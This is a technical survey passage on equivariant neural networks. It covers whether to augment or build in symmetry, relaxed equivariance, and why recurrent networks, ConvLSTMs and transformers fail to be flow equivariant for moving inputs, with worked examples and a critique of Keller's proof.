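Even a perfectly equivariant network can be the wrong choice. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, but people rarely write a 6 upside down, so a digit's orientation helps to identify it. A network invariant to half turns cannot use this clue. We can treat the rotation as changing the label, or treat an upside-down 6 as still a 6, but a rare one. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* takes the second view and studies data in which some members of an orbit are more common than others.

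Its proof about gradient descent, mentioned earlier, shows that an equivariant network cannot learn from orientation because the gradient for each example is the same in every pose. Two training runs that start from the same weights stay identical at every update, even if one run changes the pose of each example independently. A network equivariant to quarter turns would therefore end up with the same weights whether its 6s were all upright or each turned at random.

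To detect a preferred pose, the same work randomly transforms half of a dataset and trains a small classifier to tell the transformed examples from the untouched ones. An accuracy of 50 per cent on new examples means the classifier found no preferred pose. For quarter turns, the maximum accuracy is 87.5 per cent, because a quarter of the random turns are by 0 degrees and leave the example unchanged. If the examples were split evenly between two of the four poses, the maximum would be 75 per cent. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 86.9 per cent, close to the maximum. For arbitrary rotations in three dimensions, the maximum is 100 per cent, and accuracy on the other datasets in the table was between 90 and 98 per cent.

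All the results below are on the original test data, without random rotations.

| Task | Ordinary network | Ordinary network, rotated training copies | Equivariant network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, accuracy (%) | 98.8 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| ModelNet40 objects, accuracy (%) | 78.1 | 62.0 | 60.1 |
| QM7b molecules, dipole error (thousandths of an atomic unit) | 100 | 52 | 41 |
| QM9 molecules, dipole error (thousandths of a debye) | 275 | 245 | 131 |

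The loss on digits was small, so handwritten 6s and 9s must differ in more than orientation. The loss was large on ModelNet40, a set of 3D models of 40 kinds of object. On the molecules, both rotated copies and built-in equivariance helped, even though the datasets have strongly preferred poses. The first two columns give a cleaner comparison, because the equivariant networks have a different design from the ordinary ones.

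A preferred pose should matter only if it helps to predict the answer. To check whether it does, the study predicted the answers from each example's orientation alone. For ModelNet40, random rotation reduced the accuracy from 12.5 to 8.9 per cent, so orientation carries some information about the class. For the molecules, random rotation made almost no difference. When the researchers aligned the QM7b molecules so that every dipole pointed along the same axis, orientation predicted the dipole well, and an ordinary network did better than an equivariant one.

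This explains the harm on ModelNet40 but not the gains on molecules. One possible reason for the gains is that small fragments of molecules occur in many orientations even if whole molecules do not. The test for a preferred pose scored 98.3 per cent on whole QM9 molecules but only 65.9 per cent on fragments of them. Equivariant layers can reuse what they learn about a fragment in all its orientations. The study did not test whether this causes the gains.

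Ignoring orientation may still be worthwhile if objects will appear in new poses after training. The ordinary networks in the first column scored only 40.7 per cent on rotated digits and 16.9 per cent on rotated ModelNet40 objects.

Averaging a trained network's outputs over a group can also increase the error when the data have a preferred pose. The earlier result that averaging never raises the mean squared error assumed symmetric inputs. Suppose the true answer is x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is 0 in all the data. Least squares can then learn the predictor x₁, which is correct on all the data. Averaging it over the swap of the two inputs gives ½x₁ + ½x₂, which is half the right answer. Training with the symmetry built in avoids this error, because the only swap-invariant linear predictors are multiples of x₁ + x₂, and the data determine the correct multiple. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* proves that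 for linear regression with more examples than weights, training on all transformed copies always helps when the target is symmetric, while averaging afterwards can increase the error without limit. With fewer examples than weights, training on transformed copies can also increase the error.

### Relaxed equivariance

When a symmetry is imperfect, the main remedy is to relax the constraint, so that a layer is biased towards equivariance but not strictly equivariant. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) describes several methods. Some networks add an unconstrained path beside each equivariant layer, and others let filter copies that would normally share weights differ slightly. Another approach adds a term to the training loss that penalises departures from equivariance.

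Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, use an unconstrained path and let the data set its strength. In its basic form, each layer computes

f(x) = βW_eq x + αWx,

where W_eq is an equivariant weight matrix and W an unconstrained one. During training, a learned function scores pairs consisting of the layer's input and the correct answer, and compares each score with the scores of transformed copies of the pair. A running average of the difference controls α. If the transformed pairs are as common as the originals, the differences cancel and α tends to zero, so the layer becomes equivariant. Otherwise α can settle at another value. The size of that value has an upper limit proportional to the distance between the data's distribution and a symmetrised version of it.

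They tested this on ModelNet40 objects, each reduced to 300 points, using a small network that is equivariant to rotations in three dimensions.

| Network | Accuracy on randomly rotated objects (%) | Accuracy on aligned objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly equivariant | 68 | 68 |
| Unconstrained path, strength not controlled | 77 | 89 |
| Unconstrained path, strength set by the data | 80 | 90 |

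The strict network was equally accurate on aligned and rotated objects because it cannot use the alignment. The relaxed network gained 22 points on aligned objects. It also gained 12 points on rotated objects, even though its unconstrained terms had shrunk to zero there by the end of training. The extra freedom may have helped training find better equivariant weights. In a separate test on recorded human movement, relaxing a strictly equivariant network reduced its prediction error from 33.9 to 22.6 for running and from 8.1 to 6.6 for walking.

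Relaxing equivariance on aligned data removes the guarantee that the error is the same in every orientation, so the 90 per cent figure applies only to aligned objects. The relaxed network may fail less badly on rotated objects than the ordinary networks above, because part of it is still equivariant, but the theory no longer guarantees this.

It is also unclear how much control the unconstrained path needs. *Asymmetry Tunneling Beyond Adaptive Equivariance Relaxation* (2026) examines a simpler design that connects an unconstrained path to a strictly equivariant network at a single point, through one adjustable factor. Setting that factor to zero would restore exact equivariance.

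Rahman and colleagues limit the equivariance error instead of requiring it to be zero. They calculate how strongly each possible pattern of weights violates equivariance under a small transformation, discard those whose violation exceeds a cut-off b, and let training combine the rest freely. For rotations of the plane, a layer's equivariance error, relative to the size of its weights and input, is then at most πb plus a remainder from an approximation in the proof. A cut-off of 0.1 limits this relative error to about 0.31 plus the remainder.

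The method raised a pretrained vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet from 81.7 to 82.3 per cent, and on images rotated by up to 30 degrees from 77.3 to 80.6 per cent. When predicting pedestrians' paths, a strictly equivariant transformer had a larger average position error than an ordinary one in four of five scenes. The softly constrained network had the smallest error in all five.

The limit applies to a single linear layer, and later layers can amplify the errors of earlier ones. Even if the whole network's error were small, the network would be less protected than an exactly equivariant one, because its accuracy could still differ between trained and unseen orientations.

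## Why does an ordinary recurrent network lose track of a moving input?

A recurrent network with convolutional layers stores features of past frames at particular positions in its hidden state. If the input moves, the stored features stay where they were, while features from new frames appear at other positions. This can happen even when every layer is equivariant, because equivariance only guarantees that the hidden state transforms with the input when the same transformation applies to every frame.

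### The G-RNN and its static symmetry

A G-RNN is a recurrent network whose input and memory maps are group convolutions. Keller writes its update as

hₜ₊₁ = σ(hₜ ⋆ W + fₜ ⋆ U).

A lifting layer with filter U processes the frame fₜ, and a group convolution with filter W processes the hidden state hₜ, which is a lifted map. If the group contains only shifts, both are ordinary convolutions. The state hₜ₊₁ is the first to include frame t.

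Write g·f for the sequence in which the same transformation g acts on every frame. The claim is that hₜ[g·f] = g·hₜ[f] at every time t. The proof assumes that σ acts on each number separately and that the initial state h₀ has the same value everywhere, usually zero. It then proceeds by induction:

1. At time 0 the network has received no input. Transforming a uniform state leaves it unchanged, so the claim holds.
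2. Suppose the claim holds at time t. Then hₜ₊₁[g·f] = σ((g·hₜ[f]) ⋆ W + (g·fₜ) ⋆ U).
3. Both convolutions commute with g, so this equals σ(g·(hₜ[f] ⋆ W) + g·(fₜ ⋆ U)).
4. The transformation only rearranges numbers, so it can be applied after the addition and after σ. The result is g·hₜ₊₁[f], which is the claim at time t + 1.

Step 4 works because the same g acts on both terms.

Hosseinzadeh, Keller and Puthawala (2026), in *Motion Equivariant Convolutional LSTM*, prove the same result for the ConvLSTM. This network has a second memory, the cell state c, and updates it by

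cₜ₊₁ = kₜ ⊙ cₜ + iₜ ⊙ nₜ and hₜ₊₁ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ₊₁),

where ⊙ multiplies two maps position by position. The gates kₜ, iₜ and oₜ contain numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory to keep, how much new content nₜ to add and how much to output. The network computes each gate, and the new content, from a convolution of hₜ plus a convolution of fₜ. Multiplying two maps position by position commutes with rearranging them, so the induction goes through as before.

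### What the static guarantee provides

Under the conditions on labels and loss given earlier, a G-RNN's error on a sequence stays exactly the same when every frame is rotated by the same quarter turn. In Keller's terms, this guarantee covers a rotated frame of reference but not a rotating one.

Static symmetry also affects how long a network can hold a memory. Suppose the hidden state evolves without input, as hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ), and the update is equivariant, so F(g·h) = g·F(h). If one copy of the network starts in state h and another in a slightly rotated state g·h, their states after one step are F(h) and g·F(h). These still differ by g, as they will after any number of steps. The network can therefore store an angle without its update pulling the angle towards a preferred value.

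In *Symmetry-Protected Lyapunov Neutral Modes in Equivariant Recurrent Networks*, Mo (2026) uses this to count protected memory directions. A direction is neutral if small differences along it neither grow nor shrink exponentially over time, meaning that its Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate of such growth, is zero. If G is a continuous group and H is the set of its transformations that leave the stored state unchanged, the network has at least dim(G/H) neutral directions, where dim(G/H) is the dimension of the state's orbit. For example, rotations in space have three dimensions, and one of these, rotation about an arrow's own axis, leaves the arrow unchanged. A network that stores an arrow therefore has at least two neutral directions, the two ways the arrow can tilt.

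The theorem requires exact symmetry under a continuous group and an orbit that does not collapse. The first condition excludes networks on a pixel grid, where only whole-pixel shifts are exact. A network that halves its state at every step is exactly equivariant, but its state shrinks towards zero, where all the rotated copies coincide and the stored angle is lost. Neutral directions also don't correct errors, so if noise shifts the stored angle, the error stays.

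Mo tested the theorem's consequences on a task in which a network receives a starting angle and then a velocity at every step, and must report the current angle. The theorem covers networks without input, but the argument about two copies still works here because rotating the starting angle doesn't change the velocities. Networks trained on 64 steps had to continue for 256. The equivariant network had an error of 0.041, compared with 0.117 for a version with an added asymmetric term. Three standard recurrent networks had errors above 1.45, not far from the 1.8 expected from random guessing.

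The standard networks had trained for only 120 updates, and two of them were still improving. Mo therefore trained larger versions for 500 updates and compared them on faster rotations. The best, an LSTM, had an error of 1.16, compared with 0.26 for the equivariant network with its original training. More training could narrow the gap further, so the result is better evidence that the equivariant network learns quickly than that its advantage would last.

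In this task the network receives the velocity directly and can learn to turn its memory by the right amount. A G-RNN processing a video receives only frames, and its equivariance to static transformations does not make its memory move with the input.

### Flows and flow equivariance

A flow is a transformation that grows steadily with time. For shifts at a velocity of ν places per frame, the flow ψₜ(ν) shifts frame t by tν places, so a velocity of 2 shifts frames 0, 1, 2 and 3 by 0, 2, 4 and 6 places. Applying a flow to a sequence f replaces each frame fₜ with ψₜ(ν)·fₜ, whose value at position x is fₜ(x − tν).

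The general definition is

ψₜ(ν) = exp(tν), where exp(A) = 1 + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Here ν is the generator, a matrix that gives the transformation's initial rate of change, and 1 is the identity matrix. For a rotation by an angle ω per frame, ν = ωJ, where J is the matrix of a quarter turn. Two quarter turns reverse every vector, so J² = −1, and the series adds up to cos(tω) + J sin(tω), which is a rotation by tω. We can write a shift as a matrix too, by representing the position x as the pair (x, 1), which the generator sends to (ν, 0), where ν is now the shift per frame. Applying this generator twice gives zero, so the series stops after two terms and sends x to x + tν.

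A flow starts with no transformation, and flowing for s frames and then t frames is the same as flowing for s + t frames. The second property requires constant velocity. If an object moves one place between the first two frames and three places between the next two, its movement over two frames is not twice its movement over one.

A sequence model Φ is flow equivariant for a set V of velocities when

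Φ[ψ(ν)·f] = ψ(ν)·Φ[f] for every ν in V and every sequence f.

If the input sequence starts to move, the output sequence must move with it. The latest frame in the state hₜ₊₁ is fₜ, so this state must move by ψₜ(ν). Keller presented this definition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025.

### Three frames of a moving bump

The simplest G-RNN on a line adds each frame to its memory:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + fₜ.

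Both filters have a single weight of 1 at the centre, and σ changes nothing. The memory starts at zero, and the input is a bump of 1 at one position and 0 elsewhere. In one sequence the bump stays at position 0 for three frames, and in the other it moves one position to the right per frame. The table gives the memory at positions 0, 1 and 2.

| Latest frame | Memory of the still bump | Memory of the moving bump | Memory that flow equivariance requires for the moving bump |
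|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 3 |

The still bump leaves a 3 at position 0. After two steps of motion, flow equivariance requires the same 3 at position 2, but the moving bump has left a 1 at each position it visited. No shift turns one of these memories into the other. The same network passes the static test because a bump that sits at position 2 in all three frames leaves a 3 there.

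The trail also prevents evidence from adding up across frames. Suppose every position in every frame also carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Adding three frames gives noise with a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7. The still bump adds up to a height of 3, which is 1.7 standard deviations, so it is easier to detect than in a single frame, where its height is 1 standard deviation. The moving bump has a height of only 1 at position 2, or 0.6 standard deviations, so the memory is less useful than the last frame alone.

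Forgetting shortens the trail, but the old values still don't move with the input. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues illustrate this with a moving handwritten digit and the update hₜ₊₁ = 0.92hₜ + fₜ, which leaves a fading trail behind the digit. For the bump, this update gives 2.77 at position 0 if the bump stays still, and 0.85, 0.92 and 1 at the three positions if it moves.

These accumulators are untrained, and a trained network might avoid the problem. Keller shows feature maps from a convolutional recurrent network trained to predict the next frame of a video of two drifting digits. The maps should look steady once corrected for the drift, but they gradually lose their structure. These pictures of one example show that training does not always remove the fault, but not how common it is in trained networks.

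### Keller's theorem

Repeating the earlier induction with a flow shows why the fault is general. Suppose the state at time t has moved correctly, by ψₜ₋₁(ν), since its latest frame is fₜ₋₁. The next state is then

σ(ψₜ₋₁(ν)·(hₜ[f] ⋆ W) + ψₜ(ν)·(fₜ ⋆ U)).

The two terms have moved by different amounts, so we can't take out a common factor, which we could do in step 4 of the static proof. At every update, the memory is one step behind the input.

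Keller's Theorem 3.1 is that a G-RNN with a non-zero W is not flow equivariant, except in a degenerate case. The proof assumes that such a network is flow equivariant, with filters that are not constant, and derives a contradiction from the first two frames:

1. A flow leaves frame 0 alone, so h₁ is the same for the moving sequence as for the original.
2. The moving sequence therefore gives h₂ = σ(h₁ ⋆ W + ψ₁(ν)·(f₁ ⋆ U)).
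3. Flow equivariance requires h₂ = σ(ψ₁(ν)·(h₁ ⋆ W) + ψ₁(ν)·(f₁ ⋆ U)).
4. The input terms are equal, so the memory terms must be equal too: h₁ ⋆ W = ψ₁(ν)·(h₁ ⋆ W) for every velocity ν in V.
5. The map h₁ ⋆ W must therefore have the same value at all positions that the flows connect. Keller concludes that W must be constant, which contradicts the assumption.

In the bump example, h₁ ⋆ W is the 1 at position 0, which would have to equal a 1 at position 1.

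In the degenerate case, U and W each have the same weight at every position. The network adds up the brightness of the whole frame and stores the same total everywhere. Moving an object on a grid that wraps around doesn't change the total, so the hidden state is flow invariant but holds no information about where anything is.

### Gaps in the proof

Step 4 removes σ from both sides of an equation. This is valid for a function like tanh, which never gives the same output for two different inputs, but not for the rectifier, which Keller's networks for moving digits use. The result still holds for the rectifier if U is not zero. At a given position, let a and b be the two memory terms and c the input term, so that flow equivariance requires σ(a + c) = σ(b + c). This must hold for every possible sequence, so we can choose a second frame that makes c large enough for both sums to be positive.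 The rectifier leaves positive numbers unchanged, so a must equal b.

This repair uses inputs that can be positive or negative, but pixel brightness is never negative. If U has only negative weights and the images have only positive values, the rectifier keeps the hidden state at zero. The network is then flow equivariant on images, but only because its hidden state is the same for all of them.

The theorem's list of exceptions is also too short. The contradiction in step 5 concerns W and places no restriction on U. Take a ring of six positions and the update

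hₜ₊₁(x) = (average of hₜ over the ring) + fₜ(x).

Here W is constant and U is not. After three frames, the memory is ⅓ at every position except one, which holds 4/3. That position is 0 for the still bump and 2 for the moving bump. The second memory is the first shifted by two places, as flow equivariance requires, so it isn't invariant to the motion. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues find the same pattern for linear filters over space and time, where flow equivariance forces the weights on earlier frames to be constant in space but leaves those on the current frame free.

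The opposite combination, a constant U and any W, makes every hidden state uniform, so the network is again flow invariant. In all these exceptions, the hidden state can carry forward how much input the network has seen, but not where that input was. A nonzero constant filter must cover the whole image, and the filters in Keller's experiments cover only three by three pixels of a much larger grid. W could therefore be constant only if it were zero, so the theorem's practical conclusion stands.

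The result also depends on which velocities V contains. If all the flows are horizontal, step 5 only requires the memory term to be uniform along each row. A network could then remember which rows were bright, because horizontal motion never changes this. If V also contains a vertical velocity of one pixel per frame, the network can't keep that information either.

### Why networks without memory pass

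A network that processes each frame separately is flow equivariant if it is equivariant on single images. If φ is such a network, its output for frame t of a moving sequence is φ(ψₜ(ν)·fₜ) = ψₜ(ν)·φ(fₜ), which is the original output moved by the same amount as the frame. The flow moves different frames by different amounts, but this causes no conflict because the network never combines two frames. Examples are a convolutional network applied to a video frame by frame and a G-RNN with W = 0. Keller calls this trivial flow equivariance.

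A network that processes each frame separately can't use information that is spread over several frames. It can't predict where a ball will be next, because a single picture doesn't show the ball's velocity, and it can't average out noise over time. The difficulty is combining flow equivariance with a memory of where things were.

### Gated networks, state-space models and transformers

Keller says that the bump example also applies to most other sequence models, but does not work through each case. The reason a model loses track of the moving input differs somewhat between architectures.

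Gates can remove the trail. Suppose a network adds 1 to its memory wherever the current frame is bright and resets the memory to 0 wherever it is dark. The still bump again leaves a 3 at position 0. The moving bump now leaves 0, 0, 1, so the trail is gone, but the count restarts at each new position and never reaches 3. A ConvLSTM's cell state has the same limitation, because its gates keep each old value at the position where it was stored. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues prove that a ConvLSTM is not flow equivariant unless its filters satisfy a special condition.

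State-space models update their hidden state linearly, as hₜ₊₁ = Ahₜ + Bfₜ, where A and B are matrices. When both are the identity, this is the accumulator in the table, so the same counterexample applies. Neural ODEs replace the separate steps with a differential equation for the hidden state. In the corresponding example, the hidden state changes at a rate equal to the current input, so a moving bump leaves a continuous streak instead of separate copies.

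Transformers have no hidden state to lag behind, since they have direct access to all the earlier frames, but they still have to combine values from different frames. A layer that averages the frames so far, at each position separately, gives 1 at position 0 for the still bump. For the moving bump, it gives ⅓ at each of positions 0, 1 and 2 instead of 1 at position 2.

Attention across space and time is more flexible, because a token can draw on tokens at other positions. The attention weights usually depend on the tokens' positions, through position vectors or something similar. In the still sequence, the bump's tokens in frames 0 and 2 are at the same position, while in the moving one they are two positions apart, so the attention weights between them can change. If the layer had no information about position, it would be flow equivariant, since motion would only reorder the tokens within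 each frame. But like the network with a constant W, it could then use what earlier frames contained but not how it was arranged.

According to Khaliliya and Keller's *Flow Equivariant Transformers*, ordinary transformers may process two views of the same sequence as unrelated inputs when the views come from frames of reference that move differently. A transformer trained on scenes filmed by a still camera is therefore not guaranteed to work when the camera moves, even at constant speed.

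## Could better weights repair the failure?

Convolutional and steerable layers get their static symmetries from constraints on their weights, and a similar constraint might give flow equivariance. Keller's theorem rules this out for a G-RNN with small filters, but a G-RNN is only one way to combine frames. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues examine two others, the gated ConvLSTM and linear filters over space and time.

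### Filters that span space and time

Treat a video as a function f(x, t) of position and time. A space-time filter K has a weight for every offset in space and every lag in time:

Φ[f](x, t) = Σ f(y, s) K(x − y, t − s), summed over all positions y and frames s.

Every linear map that commutes with shifts in space and in time has this form. A flow with velocity ν sends the point (x, t) to (x + νt, t), which physicists call a Galilean boost, so the moving video is f(x − νt, t). The constraint on K follows in four steps:

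1. Filtering the moving video gives Σ f(y − νs, s) K(x − y, t − s).
2. Renaming the positions, with y in place of y − νs, turns this into Σ f(y, s) K(x − y − νs, t − s).
3. Flow equivariance requires the original output moved by νt, which is Σ f(y, s) K(x − νt − y, t − s).
4. The two sums must agree for every video, so the weights must agree. With z for x − y − νt and τ for the lag t − s, this means K(z + ντ, τ) = K(z, τ) for every offset z and velocity ν.

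At lag 0 the condition doesn't constrain the weights on the current frame. At any other lag, some velocity shifts z to any other offset, so K must have the same value at all offsets. The result is slightly weaker on a pixel grid with whole-pixel velocities. For example, at lag 2 the condition requires equal weights only at offsets an even number of pixels apart, so the weights could alternate, but the pattern would still have to repeat across the whole image.

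If all the weights on an earlier frame are equal, that frame contributes only its total brightness to the output, as in the exceptions to Keller's theorem. A local filter has zero weights outside a small region, so if its weights on each earlier frame are equal, they must all be zero.

No better choice of K would repair the failure, as a lamp on a moving train illustrates. If the lamp flashes twice, a passenger sees both flashes in the same place, while someone on the platform sees them a hundred metres apart. A filter that treats the two viewpoints alike therefore cannot use the distance between the flashes.

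### Richer features and nonlinear layers

Steerable features offer more freedom, and one could try them here. If a matrix ρ(ν) describes how a boost mixes the numbers stored at each position, the condition becomes

K(x + ντ, τ) = ρ_out(ν) K(x, τ) ρ_in(ν)⁻¹.

The filter can now vary in space, but its value at x = 0 still determines all its other values at the same lag τ. Suppose the input is an ordinary image and the output is a pair (a, b) that a boost turns into (a + νb, b). If the filter has the value (0, 1) at x = 0, it must be (x/τ, 1) everywhere else, so its first weight grows in proportion to distance. The filter also can't be local, because its values at a given lag are related by invertible matrices, so if one is non-zero, all of them are.

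A related result concerns the values in a map instead of their positions. When a whole fluid starts to drift, its velocity at every point changes by the same constant c. *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization* (2020) proves that if every layer of a convolutional network responds to this change by adding c to its output, the network is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant. This is because, if the weights of a filter add up to k, adding c to the input adds kc to the filtered value z. The nonlinearity σ must then satisfy σ(z + kc) = σ(z) + c for all z and c, which is only possible if σ is a straight line.

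Amarel and colleagues cite the 2020 work for the claim that only affine maps can be exactly equivariant to Galilean boosts, and they left boosts out of their study of learned symmetries. The claim is too strong, because the 2020 work itself describes a nonlinear layer that is exactly equivariant to boosts. The layer subtracts the mean of each patch before applying the filter and the nonlinearity, then adds it back. However, this only handles the constant that a boost adds, and does not correct a memory whose contents are in the wrong place.

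### Lorentz transformations leave more room

The obstacle is specific to boosts that leave time alone. Lorentz boosts, the corresponding transformations in special relativity, change times as well as positions. With the speed of light set to 1, a boost by ν sends an offset x and lag τ to

x′ = (x + ντ)/√(1 − ν²) and τ′ = (τ + νx)/√(1 − ν²).

A Lorentz boost leaves τ² − x² unchanged. For ν = 0.6, it moves the point x = 0, τ = 1 to x = 0.75, τ = 1.25, and τ² − x² is 1 at both. An invariant filter must therefore have equal weights at these two points, even though they lie at different lags. It need not have equal weights at x = 0, τ = 1 and x = 0.6, τ = 1, because τ² − x² is 1 at the first and 0.64 at the second. A Galilean boost by 0.6 maps the first of these points to the second.

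In general the filter can be any function of τ² − x², so it can vary in space at a fixed lag. In two spatial dimensions the orbits are hyperboloids, and each one meets the plane of a given lag in a circle instead of filling the plane. The Galilean case is the limit as the speed of light, c, goes to infinity. For finite c the unchanged quantity is τ² − x²/c², and as c grows the x term shrinks to zero, leaving only the lag.

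Zhdanov, Ruhe and colleagues built working space-time convolutions of this kind in *Clifford-Steerable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024). The group of Lorentz transformations is not compact, so the standard ways of solving for steerable filters do not apply. Instead, they used a small Lorentz-equivariant network to calculate the filter's weights from the offset. *Conditional Clifford-Steerable CNNs for PDE Modeling* (2025) describes how this network first assigns each offset a set of multivectors, which are lists of numbers with a fixed rule for how they transform. A second step combines the multivectors into the matrix of weights from input to output features.

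Zhdanov and colleagues' networks forecast simulated relativistic electromagnetic fields better than both ordinary steerable networks and networks without the symmetry, across dataset sizes. This does not help with ordinary video, where objects move far below the speed of light and a Lorentz boost is practically a Galilean one. Keller adds that such networks process the whole sequence as one block of space-time, while a recurrent network receives one frame at a time.

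### Changing the coordinates

The derivation assumed that the map commutes with ordinary shifts in space. A design without this property can be equivariant to flows while using ordinary weights. For example, Zhu, Wang and Daniilidis (2019), in *Motion Equivariant Networks for Event Cameras with the Temporal Normalization Transform*, divide each position by the time since the start of the recording. This sends a point at x + νt to x/t + ν, so the flow becomes a shift by ν, and convolution is equivariant to shifts.

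For example, a still point at position 2 has the rescaled positions 2, 1 and 0.5 at times 1, 2 and 4. If the point instead starts from there at time 0 and moves at 3 places per unit of time, it is at 5, 8 and 14, which become 5, 4 and 3.5. Each rescaled position has increased by 3. But placing a still point at position 2 instead of 0 increases its rescaled positions by 2, 1 and 0.5, which is not a shift. To recover the lost symmetry under changes of position, Zhu and colleagues add a network that finds a landmark on the object and centres the recording on it.

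They tested the method on handwritten digits recorded by event cameras, which register brightness changes at each pixel instead of whole frames. A network trained on raw input from three camera motions was 39.6 per cent accurate on simulated motion in 30 directions. Rescaling around the image centre raised this to 59.2 per cent, and rescaling around the landmark raised it to 56.6. When tested on the three training motions, the network with raw input was slightly better, at 99.1 per cent against 98.1. The transfer is far from exact. Rescaling pushes some of the earliest events out of the image, and the method assumes constant velocity.

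### The ConvLSTM

Gates make the ConvLSTM nonlinear, so they might cancel the memory that a moving object leaves behind. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues test this with two short videos of a single bright dot. In one, the dot stays at position 0. In the other, it jumps from 0 in the first frame to ν in the second. The filters reach at most a distance R, the initial states are zero, and the jump is longer than 4R.

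As before, k, i, o and n are the filters for keeping old memory, adding content, producing output and computing the new content. The function s turns any number into a gate value between 0 and 1, with s(0) = ½.

1. The first frames are identical, so both videos give the same states c₁ = s(U_i) ⊙ tanh(U_n) and h₁ = s(U_o) ⊙ tanh(c₁). These are zero beyond a distance R from position 0.
2. The recurrent filters spread h₁ by at most another R, so the first frame has no influence beyond 2R.
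3. In the second frame of the moving video, the dot is too far away to affect the region around position 0. The cell state there comes from memory alone: c₁ ⊙ s(W_k ⋆ h₁) + s(W_i ⋆ h₁) ⊙ tanh(W_n ⋆ h₁).
4. Flow equivariance requires this region to match the region at the same displacement from the still dot. No dot has been near there, so the hidden state is zero.

The expression in step 3 must therefore be zero at every position, so the old memory the network keeps must exactly cancel what that memory causes it to write.

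If every filter has a single weight, and all the weights are zero except the input weight for new content, chosen so that tanh(U_n) = 0.8, then every gate is ½, c₁ = 0.4 and h₁ ≈ 0.19. The memory left behind after the second frame is ½ × 0.4 = 0.2, so the condition fails. A recurrent weight W_n of about −2.23 cancels this memory by writing −0.2 in the same place, but weights of −2.2 or −2.3 don't cancel it exactly.

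The general argument is similar. The left-behind memory is a smooth function of the weights, built from sums, products and exponentials. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume in the space of weights, just as a curve takes up no area on a sheet of paper. The example with W_n = 0 rules out the first possibility.

Weights from a set of measure zero can still be useful. Circulant matrices have measure zero among all matrices, and convolutional networks use them deliberately. But the same two videos suggest that the special weights don't give a useful network. The network has no memory of the first frame at the moving dot's new position, so the hidden state there is the same as after one frame. Flow equivariance then requires the still dot to leave the same hidden state after two frames as after one, so seeing it twice cannot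 strengthen the evidence for it. The example with −2.23 also fails this requirement, since the cell state at the dot is 0.49 in the still video and 0.40 in the moving one.

### What the fast dot leaves open

The probe requires the dot to jump more than about 5.7 pixels per frame, because a three-by-three filter reaches √2 pixels at its corners. The digits in Hosseinzadeh and colleagues' training data move at most two pixels per frame along each axis. The measure-zero argument extends to slower motion. With W_n = 0 in the example, a dot that moves one pixel per frame also leaves 0.2 behind, so almost all weights break the symmetry at that velocity too. The second conclusion is harder to extend, because the filters overlap both the old and new positions of a slow dot.

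This overlap lets training produce a recurrent filter that moves the memory. For example, a weight of 1 on the left neighbour and 0 elsewhere moves it one place to the right at every step. The table compares this filter with the accumulator that keeps its memory in place, after three frames of a bump that starts at position 0.

| Motion of the bump | Memory that stays in place | Memory that moves one place right per step |
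|---|---|---|
| Still | 3 at position 0 | 1 at positions 0, 1 and 2 |
| One place right per frame | 1 at positions 0, 1 and 2 | 3 at position 2 |
| Two places right per frame | 1 at positions 0, 2 and 4 | 1 at positions 2, 3 and 4 |

Each filter accumulates evidence at one velocity and smears it at the others. A network with many channels could learn both filters. In two dimensions, a three-by-three filter can produce nine whole-pixel movements, counting no movement, but it cannot move a memory by two pixels in one step.

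Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015) introduced the ConvLSTM in *Convolutional LSTM Network* to forecast rain from radar images, and they already expected larger recurrent filters to capture faster motion. They trained networks to predict videos of two bouncing digits. Each cell of the hidden state covered four by four pixels and the digits moved three to five pixels per frame, so the network had to shift its memory of a digit by about one cell per step.

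| Layers | Recurrent filter | Weights (millions) | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5×5 | 10.0 | 3,734 |
| 2 | 1×1 | 11.6 | 4,783 |
| 3 | 5×5 | 7.6 | 3,671 |
| 3 | 1×1 | 8.8 | 4,232 |

A one-by-one recurrent filter cannot move a memory, and the networks that used one did worse despite having more weights and larger input filters. In *Deep Multi-Kernel Convolutional LSTM Networks and an Attention-Based Mechanism for Videos*, Agethen and Hsu (2019) varied the speed of a single digit and compared recurrent filters three, five and seven pixels wide. The loss grew much faster with speed for the smaller filters. But larger filters need more computation, and a five-by-five filter takes 2.8 times the arithmetic of a three-by-three one.

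Hosseinzadeh and colleagues found a sign that a network had learned one-pixel shifts in a harder task, where a digit made of random noise moves over a noisy background and can't be seen in any single frame. They trained a ConvLSTM with three-by-three filters on speeds of up to two pixels per frame along each axis, then tested it at other maximum speeds. Its accuracy rose when the maximum was one pixel. They attribute this to the recurrent filter, which can move the memory along with a digit at that speed. For faster digits, the network can only compare the last two frames. That also fails beyond three pixels per frame, because the input and recurrent filters together reach only that far.

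The flow equivariant version of the network did not improve at speed 1, so the slower test was probably not just easier for every network. But that version already had much higher accuracy, so it had less room to improve. The explanation is also based on the network's behaviour, not on an inspection of its filters. And the ConvLSTM learned to do better than guessing in only some training runs.

Keller's experiments suggest that training does not reliably find the right shifts. An ordinary G-RNN learned to predict digits at the velocities in its training data but failed at higher ones. A second test used human action recognition on videos whose frames drifted by up to two pixels per step along each axis. One network had a copy of the hidden state for each velocity and learned to move each copy with a small convolutional filter. Its accuracy was 63.9 per cent, against 66.5 per cent for an ordinary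 G-RNN and 71.6 per cent for a network with the same copies and fixed shifts. The standard deviations were two to four points, so the learned movements brought no detectable gain over the ordinary network.

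## How can a bank of moving memories restore the symmetry?

An ordinary recurrent network fails on moving inputs because its memory stays in place, so the simplest repair is to move the memory too. Keller starts with the accumulator from the moving-bump example and shifts its memory one place to the right before adding each frame:

hₜ₊₁ = shift₁[hₜ] + fₜ.

Like the recurrent filter that moves its memory one place per step, this update works at only one velocity and smears a still bump.

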